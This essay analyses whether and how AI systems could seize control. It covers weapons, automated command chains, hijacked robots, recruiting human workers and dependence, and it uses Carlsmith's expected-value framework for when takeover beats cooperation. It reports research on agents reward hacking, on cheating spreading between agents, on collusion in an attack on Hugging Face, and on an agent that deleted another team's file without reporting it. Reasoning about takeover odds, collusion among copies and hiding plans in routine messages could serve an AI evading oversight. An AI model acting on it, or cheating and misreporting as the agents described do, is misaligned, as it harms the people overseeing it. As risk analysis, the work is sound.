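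Winning a war also takes more than production. People would start with the weapons they already had, and they could destroy factories faster than the AI could build them. An AI that reached supremacy while its owners still trusted it would be in a much better position, because it would never have had to fight while it was weaker.

### Seizing existing weapons

Jake Steckler, who commanded a US Army company with attack helicopters and drones, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, persuade armed forces not to fight, or combine these approaches. He thinks AI might overcome any one obstacle but is unlikely to overcome all of them.

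Each obstacle on a route lowers AI's chance of completing it. If a route has five obstacles, and AI has a 60% chance of overcoming each one once it is past those before it, its chance of overcoming all five is about 8%. But AI could succeed by any of the three routes. If each had an independent 8% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be about 22%. In practice, the chances would be linked. An AI good enough at hacking to get past one obstacle would probably get past others, while a failed attempt on one route would alert the people guarding the rest.

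Most of an army's weapons would be hard to seize through computer networks alone. Steckler points out that US forces have over 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate and guard most of this equipment, and it generally has no internet connection. He says his own company had about $400 million worth of equipment, and that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

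Even most of today's "AI-enabled" drones still have human pilots, according to Steckler. Crews also have to switch on the small ones and load larger ones onto catapults. The drones' software is built for narrow tasks, unlike the general-purpose models that people worry about.

Some drones, however, already fly without a pilot. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI trained to target fuel canisters guided drones that were beyond their operators' control. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The attack shows that an army will give up control of a drone in flight, but software that recognises fuel canisters cannot plan a war, and Steckler's point about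 launch crews still applies.

Steckler also doubts that armed forces could change quickly enough to become vulnerable. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. American nuclear command systems used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. These examples show how slowly armed forces can change in peacetime, but they can change quickly in war. The United States built tens of thousands of tanks between 1940 and 1945.

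Armed forces can also adopt software without replacing their ships and aircraft. In August 2026, NATO announced that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). The system helps headquarters follow events and make decisions. An AI inside such a system could influence what commanders believed, though it would not control any weapons.

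A person who approves a strike based on an AI's report can check the report only as well as their other sources of information allow. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that an incident during the American war with Iran showed the limits of keeping a "human in the loop". Many people still hope this safeguard will prevent disaster. Their model is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. An AI that had to deceive many officers repeatedly would also risk exposure each time.

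### When fewer people can refuse

The most serious challenge to Steckler is that automation could change military command. Today, an order such as "take this island" passes down through many officers, each of whom turns it into more detailed orders. They are supposed to obey, but any of them can question or delay an order, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. The whole force therefore won't automatically act on a bad order from the top.

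*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how automation could remove this protection. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or refused. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general goal, such as suppressing air defences, and divides the work among the others. If armies replaced each level of command in this way, one person would eventually direct an otherwise automated force. A single hack, coup or misaligned system could then turn that force against everyone else.

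Torges thinks control can be dangerous before it becomes that concentrated. The risk grows as fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force. An AI might find it nearly impossible to compromise a thousand officers but much easier to compromise five command systems, especially if the systems all ran the same model.

Steckler thinks we shouldn't assume that foreign rivalry would suddenly make the US military dependent on AI. Torges expects rivalry to push armies towards automation, because they may feel they have to match an enemy that has automated. They disagree mainly about speed. Slow peacetime procurement supports Steckler's view, but the drone war in Ukraine supports Torges's, because an army that is losing people every day is less willing to tolerate delays from its own bureaucracy.

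An automated army need not be easy to seize. Torges recommends methods that nuclear-armed states developed to protect their weapons. Cryptographic checks can confirm that an order is genuine. Designers can limit how much of the force any one system can reach and avoid giving every unit the same weakness. Governments can also require more than one party to approve the use of force. Torges expects commanders to accept the technical protections, because these preserve their control, but to resist rules that let others block their orders.

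### Building weapons without anyone noticing

An AI that could not seize enough weapons might build them in its own factories, take over automated factories or persuade people to do the work. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks that writers on AI risk greatly underestimate how hard this would be. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026), he accepts that misaligned superintelligence may be possible, but objects that they treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough hacker can break into.

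An AI can copy a program in seconds, but moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. A container ship needs about two weeks or more to cross the Pacific, however intelligent its navigator. Kaveh also objects to the comparison with chess, where spectators can be confident that the stronger player will win even if they don't know how. The comparison leaves out the time an AI would spend waiting for materials such as steel.

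He considers it logistically impossible to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without detection. "Impossible" is too strong for a small plot, but secrecy gets much harder as a plot grows. If each site independently had a 99% chance of staying hidden for a year, ten sites would have about a 90% chance of all staying hidden, and a thousand sites about a 0.004% chance. Weapons that need few sites, such as engineered pathogens, would therefore be easier to prepare in secret than robot armies.

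Kaveh mainly criticizes predictions of human extinction, particularly the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030. A takeover that left people alive might need much less material. If companies and governments paid for the AI to build automated factories because they were useful, it would not have to hide the factories, only what it intended to do with them.

An AI that controlled automated factories would still have to convert them to make weapons. American carmakers needed months to retool after they stopped making civilian cars in early 1942. General-purpose robots could shorten the job, but explosives and missiles need particular materials that governments could watch for. Detection would depend on whether people could still inspect the factories without relying on the same AI to tell them what was inside.

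### Persuading people not to fight

AI would need the fewest machines if it could get its opponents to surrender. Steckler describes two ways this might happen. AI might get armed forces to stand down by threatening, blackmailing or persuading their leaders to give the order. Or it might control something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that people would judge resistance too risky.

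The independence that Torges values in soldiers could also help humans resist an AI, since officers who can refuse to attack civilians can also refuse to surrender to a machine. An AI that blackmailed one president would still face other governments, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. It would have to convince all of them, at around the same time, that its threats were real and that giving in would be safer than fighting.

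Better technology doesn't reliably make people give up. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that AI-aided air power failed in the American war on Iran. One war is weak evidence about an AI opponent that might not care about casualties or public opinion, but it counts against the idea that the side with better AI can simply frighten the other into obedience.

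### Could one AI company overpower a country?

Steckler assumes that AI would face a modern army with modern weapons, but Cotra describes a situation in which those weapons might be out of date. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that people will increasingly need AI to defend them against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Every military would eventually depend on AI for protection against other AI-run militaries.

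The leading AI companies are within a few months of each other, but Cotra thinks this could change if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Competitors' systems might then be useless against the leading company, and the police and the army would have to rely on that company alone.

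The company could sell them an AI secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. Cotra thinks it plausible that such weapons would threaten the US military, though she says this depends on how quickly AI improves.

Steckler's and Kaveh's objections also apply to the company. After designing a weapon, it would still have to get materials, build prototypes, test them and make enough weapons to matter. It would also have offices, staff and bank accounts within reach of the government it was threatening. Fully automated production would remove some of these obstacles, but only if the company controlled the factories. A lead in cyberattacks would be more immediately useful, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

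Cotra's example is also mainly about people using AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses this danger at length and identifies company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. If the AI had goals of its own, loyalty tests aimed at the chief executive might not detect them.

Cotra proposes two laws. One would require AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so that nobody could keep a far better one secret. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop executives from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to check compliance with both. The sales rule would also give other countries, and criminals, access to any model the leading company used.

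### Robots that people have already bought

Several of Steckler's obstacles don't apply to civilian machines, because people buy them, put them in useful places and connect them to the internet for updates. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that millions of robots, including driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots, could be one software update away from serving an enemy. If many models shared a flaw, a hostile country or a rogue AI might take over a large number at once.

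Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency crews, and automated trains block the railway. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs are slow if robots have replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them, because nobody trusts the robots any more.

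That would be a catastrophe, but it would leave the US armed forces intact. To take control, an AI would also have to stop people from recovering from the sabotage that Vermeer and colleagues describe. Hijacked robots would need charging and repairs while their owners tried to disable them. In 2026, there were still only tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and most industrial robots could not leave their factories.

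Smith's bet assumes a world with far more robots, and the warning matters most in such a world. Millions of robots able to repair power lines could also cut them, and many would be inside military supply depots. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building safety in from the start, favouring specialised robots, setting security standards and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can lift a crate but can't climb stairs is less useful to a hijacker, but also to its owner. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that limits on robots could hurt a country's competitiveness.

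### If full automation has already happened

Several of these objections apply mainly to the years before full automation. If AI already ran the mines, ships and factories, it would not need to build a machine civilisation or recruit people to run its headquarters, and Kaveh's point about hauling materials would mostly no longer apply.

Steckler's objections about military equipment still apply, because automating AI production doesn't automate armies. A country could automate its mines and still have crews in its submarines. The slow procurement he describes would even help, by keeping old crewed equipment in service long after better machines existed. Aircraft with no network connection, though a disadvantage against a human enemy, are a valuable reserve against a hostile AI.

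Those crews would need fuel, food, ammunition and spare parts, and in a fully automated economy the AI could stop making these supplies. If it did, the crews would have to win before their stocks ran out.

People could do more against the AI by cutting power than by bombing chip factories. Data centres often keep only a day or two of fuel for their backup generators, but processors last much longer. If they failed at the 9% a year implied by Meta's training figures, about 62% would still work after five years without replacements. Destroying the power grid would also deprive people of water, refrigeration and hospitals, however. Both sides might hesitate to do it, and an AI that had prepared dispersed power supplies would gain a large advantage.

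The outcome would therefore depend heavily on whether people still had substantial forces that could act without AI in the first days or weeks. If they did, the AI could cause immense damage but might still fail to take control. If armies were automated as well, and machines had reached supremacy in production, few physical obstacles would remain. Cotra thinks takeover would then be trivial for AI systems that wanted it, which seems reasonable if the safeguards Torges describes were missing or had failed.

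### RAND's four requirements

On human extinction, the harder goal, Vermeer's team at RAND began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity:

1. the goal of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
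3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without human support.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four would fail. It also thought people could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, although none of the extinction scenarios could themselves happen by accident. Vermeer therefore doesn't dismiss the danger and supports AI safety research, but he opposes shutting down AI development because people value its likely benefits.

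Smith's three capabilities would meet the fourth requirement and make the third easier to meet, since robots could do work that would otherwise need human accomplices. They would not give the AI the goal. They also would not give it control of weapons or chemical plants outside its own production chain, though they might make that control easier to get.

Critics of the RAND study object that it tested only nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, when a more capable AI might find other methods. The criticism is fair, though a method nobody can describe is hard to assess. Their better objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace, so the difficulty of killing everyone at once offers little protection.

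The critics cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about 0.01%. The country surrendered almost immediately. The example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but Germany needed more than the bombing to force the surrender. Its army had already invaded, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and it was threatening to bomb other cities. The bombing worked because the Dutch knew an army was there to back it up. An AI would need a comparable force, or would have to make people believe it had one.

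## Would AI systems try to take control, and would they act together?

An AI that is able to take control might not want to, so to expect a takeover, we need some reason to think the AI would choose one. Similarly, an anaesthetist could kill a patient on any working day, but measuring the anaesthetist's skill wouldn't help us predict whether that will happen.

### Why power helps with many goals

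Suppose one AI is trying to cure a disease, another to make a company profitable and a third to prove theorems. More money and computing power would help all three, and none could achieve its goal if people switched it off or replaced that goal. AI systems with very different final goals could therefore all seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

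The argument is stronger for small steps than for large ones. Keeping an extra server takes little effort and might help with almost anything. Trying to overpower humanity might help too, but it would risk everything the AI already has. Thorstad's objection that he would like more money but would not rob a bank applies to large steps like this.

The argument is also about the goals an AI could have, but the danger depends on the goals developers actually produce. Joe Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of arranging car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect the next car off the production line to fail. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether developers can shape an AI's goals reliably enough for the comparison to hold.

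### What an AI would have to weigh

Carlsmith also sets out what would have to be true for an AI to choose takeover. It must be able to make plans and stick to them, and consider enough options for takeover to be among them. It must have goals for the world that extend far enough into the future for takeover to be useful. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Finally, it must rate takeover above its alternatives.

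That comparison depends on how much the AI values five things:

- what it can get by continuing to cooperate;
- the world it would have after a successful takeover;
- avoiding the things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
- avoiding the consequences of a failed attempt;
- and, since none of these settles the matter alone, how likely it thinks success is.

Let *C* be the value of cooperating, *S* the value of success after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there, *F* the value of failure and *p* the chance of success. An attempt has an expected value of *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. If *S* is greater than *C*, and *C* is greater than *F*, the attempt beats cooperation when

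*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose an AI values cooperation at 60 points, a successful takeover at 100, and a failed one, after which people delete it, at 0. If a takeover has a 10% chance of success, an attempt is worth 10 points on average, so the AI cooperates. If the chance is 90%, an attempt is worth 90 points, so it tries to take over, even though its goals haven't changed. People who had watched it cooperate for years when its chances were low would have learned little about what it would do when they were high.

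The three capabilities could raise those odds, but they could also change how much each outcome is worth to the AI. An AI that seized power while people still made its chips would have to keep those people working or lose its hardware. If that cut the value of success to 50 points, cooperating would be better even if victory were certain. Automated production would remove this reason for restraint. An AI that could hide copies of itself would also have less to lose from failure.

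| Situation | Cooperation | Success | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60 | 100 | 0 | over 60% |
| AI still needs people to make its chips | 60 | 50 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| Hidden copies would survive a failed attempt | 60 | 100 | 20 | over 50% |
| AI strongly dislikes lying and violence | 60 | 70 | 0 | over 86% |
| People offer AI more for cooperating | 90 | 100 | 0 | over 90% |

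The last row shows that automation could also make conflict less likely. In a much richer economy, people could afford to give AI systems more of what they want, if people knew what that was and the systems trusted them to deliver it.

The points are invented, and Carlsmith himself thinks it far from obvious that AI systems will decide by anything like expected value. The decision would also depend on the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. An overconfident AI might attack too early and lose, which would harm some people but warn everyone else.

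Carlsmith uses the framework mainly to show how heavily the classic case for AI risk relies on takeover being easy. If success is nearly certain, the AI hardly has to consider failure, and even a slight preference for a world it controls is enough to motivate a takeover. He discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. That would be an absurd reason to attempt a risky takeover, but it is less absurd if the AI gives up nothing by trying.

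Prohibitions also work better when there are few routes to power. If an AI could gain power only by deceiving people, a strong aversion to deception might be enough to stop it. If it had hundreds of routes, it might find one its prohibitions didn't cover. For instance, it might refuse to kill anyone but be willing to design another system that would.

### Smith's case for peace

In Noahpinion, Smith writes that he expects an AI able to run the physical world to see peaceful coexistence as a better long-term choice than genocide. His evidence is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he tentatively expects the same of smarter AI.

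In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) had been less sure that anyone could know what a superintelligence would do. He compared people wondering about this to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills. If the gap in intelligence is that wide, a pattern among humans is not much of a guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

The pattern also has explanations that might not apply to AI. Rich countries trade with each other, and a war between them would destroy factories and skilled workforces that the winner could not easily replace. Many also have nuclear weapons or allies that do. In Carlsmith's terms, they gain a lot from cooperating and are unlikely to win a war without heavy losses. Full automation could weaken both reasons. People might still have something to trade with an AI that was better at everything, but the AI would have to value it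 more than the land and energy that people used.

Smith's own comparison with European settlers makes the problem worse, because wealth did not make Europeans peaceful towards people who could not stop them. Europeans were richer than the peoples they conquered, and their overseas empires were largest around 1920, when Europe was much richer and better educated than it had been a century earlier.

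Around the Great Lakes, Europeans and Native American nations traded and made alliances for much of the 18th century, while neither side could dominate the other. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer needed those alliances, and within a few decades it had taken most of the region's land. Americans had wanted land all along, and the main change was in their ability to take it, as in the example where an AI's odds rise from 10% to 90%.

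Smith could fairly answer that attitudes have changed since then, and that AI systems learn from the writings of people who now condemn those conquests. That is a reason for hope, and it doesn't assume that intelligence alone makes anyone kind. But an AI can understand an argument for peace without being motivated by it.

Even if Smith is right about genocide, he may not have given a reason to expect people to stay in control, because people in the good future he describes are safe and comfortable but have lost the power to decide what happens. That future resembles the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which AIs run civilisation and look after a humanity that is mostly useless to them. Smith calls it a much nicer version of how the United States treats Native Americans today.

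### How often agents cheat

Researchers can't safely test whether an AI would take over the world by giving it a real chance to, so they measure smaller kinds of misbehaviour. The most common is reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people or software judge its work.

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test of 20 models measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted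 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
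| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be largely luck, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for luck to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Different tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave less comforting results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, from The Next Web, describes AISI's hacking tests, in which all five models took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. These results are compatible with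 the earlier ones, because a model that cheats in 1% of runs will still cheat somewhere if testers run it often enough, and hard hacking tasks may lead to more cheating than ordinary ones.

Gray Swan lists reward hacking under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. But cheating on a task is weak evidence that a system would seek control of anything larger. The agent that deleted the file did so to finish a job. Deleting it took one step, the agent probably predicted no penalty, and power would have been of no use to it once the job was over. A takeover would require a system to pursue an aim for months and take great risks for it.

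Cheating is better evidence about how well prohibitions hold. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule to pass a test shows that at least that rule doesn't bind it. Faisal also cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the broader view that such cheating signals trouble when the stakes are higher. The Anthropic finding gives that view some support, but more serious misbehaviour in an experiment falls far short of planning against humanity.

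Low scores are not conclusive either. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% suggests that it is a reliable assistant, but only shows how it behaves when it has no prospect of taking power. A system that would attack only if it were likely to succeed would also behave well in those conditions.

### Rival systems as a check

If an AI tried to take control, other AI systems might help people stop it. Smith expects AI to remain fragmented, because no company has had a monopoly even briefly. If the AI that writes software for tractors and harvesters went rogue, he thinks there is a good chance that people could use another AI to repair the damage. He admits that the AIs might all collude, or that the rogue one might lock people out before another could help.

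Karnofsky rejects this hope of a balance of power in Cold Takes. He argues that if AI systems collectively have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the numbers and resources of all the AIs against those of all the humans, no matter how many companies own the AIs. He also thinks warning signs might not save us. Revolutions have warning signs too, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

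His answer is right if its conditions hold, but he assumes that AIs would coordinate instead of arguing for it. His account of how they would do so is little more than a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. An AI could easily send messages, but it would have a harder time knowing whether the AI receiving them would join the plot or report it.

AI systems could also have goals that conflict with people's without sharing goals with each other. An AI that wanted to fill the world with data centres and one that wanted to preserve every forest would be a problem both for humanity and for each other. They might still ally against people, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany, and quarrel later.

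AI systems that took control together would also have to share what they gained. Suppose five systems with unrelated goals divided the world equally, and each valued its share in proportion to its size. Success would be worth 20 points to each instead of 100, well below the 60 they get from cooperating with people. An AI with modest needs, unlike an ambitious one, might be satisfied with a fifth of the world.

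### Copies, strangers and trust

Identical copies have an advantage in working together if they all want the same outcome in the world, because they have nothing to divide and any copy can continue another's work. Copies can still be rivals if each one's goal is about itself, for example if each wants its own task to get the highest mark.

Copies would also find it easier to trust each other. If a plotting AI approached 20 others, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 36% chance that none of them did. Twenty copies of one model in similar situations would probably respond in nearly the same way, so approaching all 20 might be almost as safe as approaching one. By the same reasoning, a company gains little security by assigning copies of a model to watch one another.

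Different companies' models may share flaws, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and often on the output of other models. But the models' owners have strong reasons to make them loyal to different employers and to reward them for exposing a competitor's rogue system.

Owners can also make it harder for AI systems to trust each other. A company could pose as a rebellious AI, invite its own systems to conspire and see which ones accept. An AI that received a real invitation would then have to consider that it might be a trap. AI systems might get around this by inspecting each other's code or weights, but a method that let one AI verify another's intentions could well help people do the same. Such inspection would give the AIs an advantage only if they could understand each other in ways that people and their monitoring tools could not.

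The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed much less reassurance than this reasoning suggests. They came from at least two models, yet Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents reasoned that the work would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". When agents had little computing budget left, some others pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

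That is the best evidence so far against relying on agents to be suspicious of strangers. However, one company had built all of these agents, they were all trying to fool the same scorer, and there was no rival's AI among them with a reason to report them. They developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

Misbehaviour can also spread without agents planning it together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. OpenAI's small model Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had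 seen only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, which was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings worked better in one experiment, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after a second warning. But if the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a single warning.

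These results partly support Smith. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a model from another company might be a useful check on a team of Lunas. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may not be stable.

The habit also carried over poorly from one agent to the next when written notes were the only persistent memory. Agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the notes, the rate was 39%. However, these agents were imitating each other, and a group with a deliberate plan could write its notes to preserve that plan.

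Full automation would give AI systems many more chances to cooperate, since the systems running mines, chip factories and power stations would have to exchange messages constantly to do their work, and they could hide plans for a takeover among those messages. But if different companies' systems ran different parts of the supply chain, a takeover would need the agreement of most of them, and a system that ran a chip factory and refused to supply the others could be a serious obstacle. If copies of one model ran the whole chain, that obstacle would largely disappear.

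## Could AI take control without all three?

An AI that took control could manage without capable robots if enough people kept working for it, whether for pay, under threat or by choice. People already do much of the physical work that keeps AI running, and few workers at a power station or copper mine think about whose computers they are supplying.

### How many people AI would still need

Cotra and Lee discuss a stage well before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra imagines a thousand people doing unskilled physical work while wearing cameras and earpieces. The AI sees what they see and tells them what to do, so it doesn't need people with specialised skills, such as chip engineers. Lee is usually the more sceptical of the two, but he thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can affordably replace people. This would require people to be willing, and he hopes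 they wouldn't be.

Lee thinks a thousand people would be far too few, though, and guesses that it would take tens of millions. When Cotra adds that millions of robots would do most of the work, Lee still thinks thousands of people would not be enough. But he becomes less sure of the number, which he thinks could be millions or even hundreds of millions.

The number matters to Cotra because an AI might recruit or coerce a few thousand people, but it could hardly do the same with tens of millions without the rest of the world noticing.

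An AI could recruit them with money. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, suggests that an AI might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company.

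| People needed | Pay for a year at $50,000 each | Comparable group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 million | the staff of a large factory |
| 10,000 | $500 million | an army division |
| 100,000 | $5 billion | slightly more than TSMC's staff |
| 1 million | $50 billion | about half the US armed forces, with reserves |
| 30 million | $1.5 trillion | more than all the workers in Canada |

An AI that stole as much as North Korea does could pay tens of thousands of people for a year, but nowhere near tens of millions. It could also threaten workers, and cameras would let it watch all of them at once, which no human overseer can do. But someone or something would still have to punish those who refused.

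But an AI would not have to recruit most of these people. A mining company already pays the miner in Chile, and the miner will probably keep working as long as the wages arrive. Their number becomes a problem for the AI only if they learn what they are supporting and can act together to stop.

Even then, rulers can depend on a hostile population for a long time. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with roughly 1,000 senior civil servants, 75,000 British soldiers and about twice as many Indian soldiers. It relied on Indians for almost all the work, including much of the fighting. Organised refusal to cooperate helped end British rule, but only after decades. An AI that needed tens of millions of people could therefore still take control, though those people would have a way to resist.

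Neither Cotra nor Lee had a measured figure, and nobody appears to have published one since. Part of the difficulty is deciding which workers count as part of AI production. TSMC, ASML and the chip designer Nvidia together employed about 160,000 people around the end of 2024, many of whom worked on chips for phones and other products. The total would be far larger if it included their suppliers, the power companies and the farmers who feed all these workers.

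The answer also depends on how long the AI has to last. A nuclear power station with one large reactor typically employs 500 to 800 people and supplies about a gigawatt, enough for several hundred thousand AI processors. A few hundred more people could run the data centres. So something like a thousand skilled workers might keep a large AI population running for a year or two, if others supplied their food and spare parts. After that the reactor would need refuelling, which usually takes hundreds of extra workers. Over a decade the AI would also need new chips, and the mines and factories Lee has in mind to produce them. Cotra's figure of thousands may therefore be realistic if the AI only has to hold out for a short time, and Lee's figure of millions if it has to sustain itself indefinitely.

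An AI could use that year or two to become less dependent. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret. She concludes that an AI that tried to take over soon would have to take steps towards supporting itself, and that people could watch for those steps.

### Control through dependence

AI systems could also gain control because people came to depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen without anyone intending it. A company first uses AI for emails and administration, then for complex projects, and later to supervise departments and manage supply chains. Business speeds up until people can no longer follow it, so the company needs more AI to keep up. Competitors that insist on human managers fall behind. Eventually people lose the skills to take the work back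 and can't turn the systems off without losing their livelihoods. Governments face the same pressure to use AI in their armed forces, because an army without it would be at a disadvantage against one that had it.

Each step can be sensible even if the result isn't. Suppose each task a company hands to AI cuts its costs by 3%. A company that refuses one such change has costs about 3% above its rivals', which it might accept for the sake of caution. Once everyone has made 20 such changes, a company that reversed them all would have costs about 84% above its rivals'. A law that applied to every domestic company would remove this disadvantage at home, but foreign rivals could still undercut those companies.

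Dependence alone does not give AI control, though. Modern societies depend completely on their power grids, but the grids don't control them. Dependence makes a system harder for people to stop, but the system gains control only if it also decides what happens and people can't change its decisions.

Smith's example of an AI that disables farm machinery is a good test of the difference. In Noahpinion, he takes the idea from "The Machine Stops", E. M. Forster's 1909 story in which most of humanity starves after the machine that cares for it stops working. Smith expects fewer people to become good at programming as AI takes over writing software. If the software failed in ten years, he thinks there might not be enough human programmers to repair it. He compares this to the supply chains that could not cope with the 2020 pandemic because companies had made them so efficient.

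Smith's evidence for the loss of skill is a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had help from AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier. The trial shows that AI can interfere with learning something new, but not that experienced programmers forget what they know. A society could also pay some experienced programmers to stay in practice, as it pays soldiers in peacetime.

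Smith also predicts famine within weeks, which is too soon. The world usually stores enough grain for three or four months, though much of it is in China. Many farmers in poorer countries also use little machinery. But food processing and transport could fail long before the grain ran out, so the disaster might still be enormous.

To gain control this way, an AI would have to make people give in by threatening to stop the machines. Its position would be weak as long as it needed people, because stopping the machines would also threaten the food supply of the workers who run its power stations. If both sides refused to cooperate, people would have months of grain, while many data centres would have only a day or two of backup fuel. An AI could take this route without robots, but capable robots would reverse people's advantage and make the route much more dangerous.

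### What people need in order to stay in control

An official can have the legal power to shut down an AI but be unable to do so in practice. In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that effective control depends on the whole arrangement around a system. People have to notice dangerous activity, identify the systems responsible, have the authority to act, and be able to isolate them. They also need independent ways to keep essential services running. These safeguards have to work together, because a shutdown button is of little use to a hospital that cannot treat patients without the system.

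In Smith's example, farmers would notice immediately that their harvesters had stopped, and they would know which machines were affected. They would have the right to replace the software but no working alternative. If manufacturers kept older versions that farmers could install without the AI's help, the same failure might delay them by only a few days.

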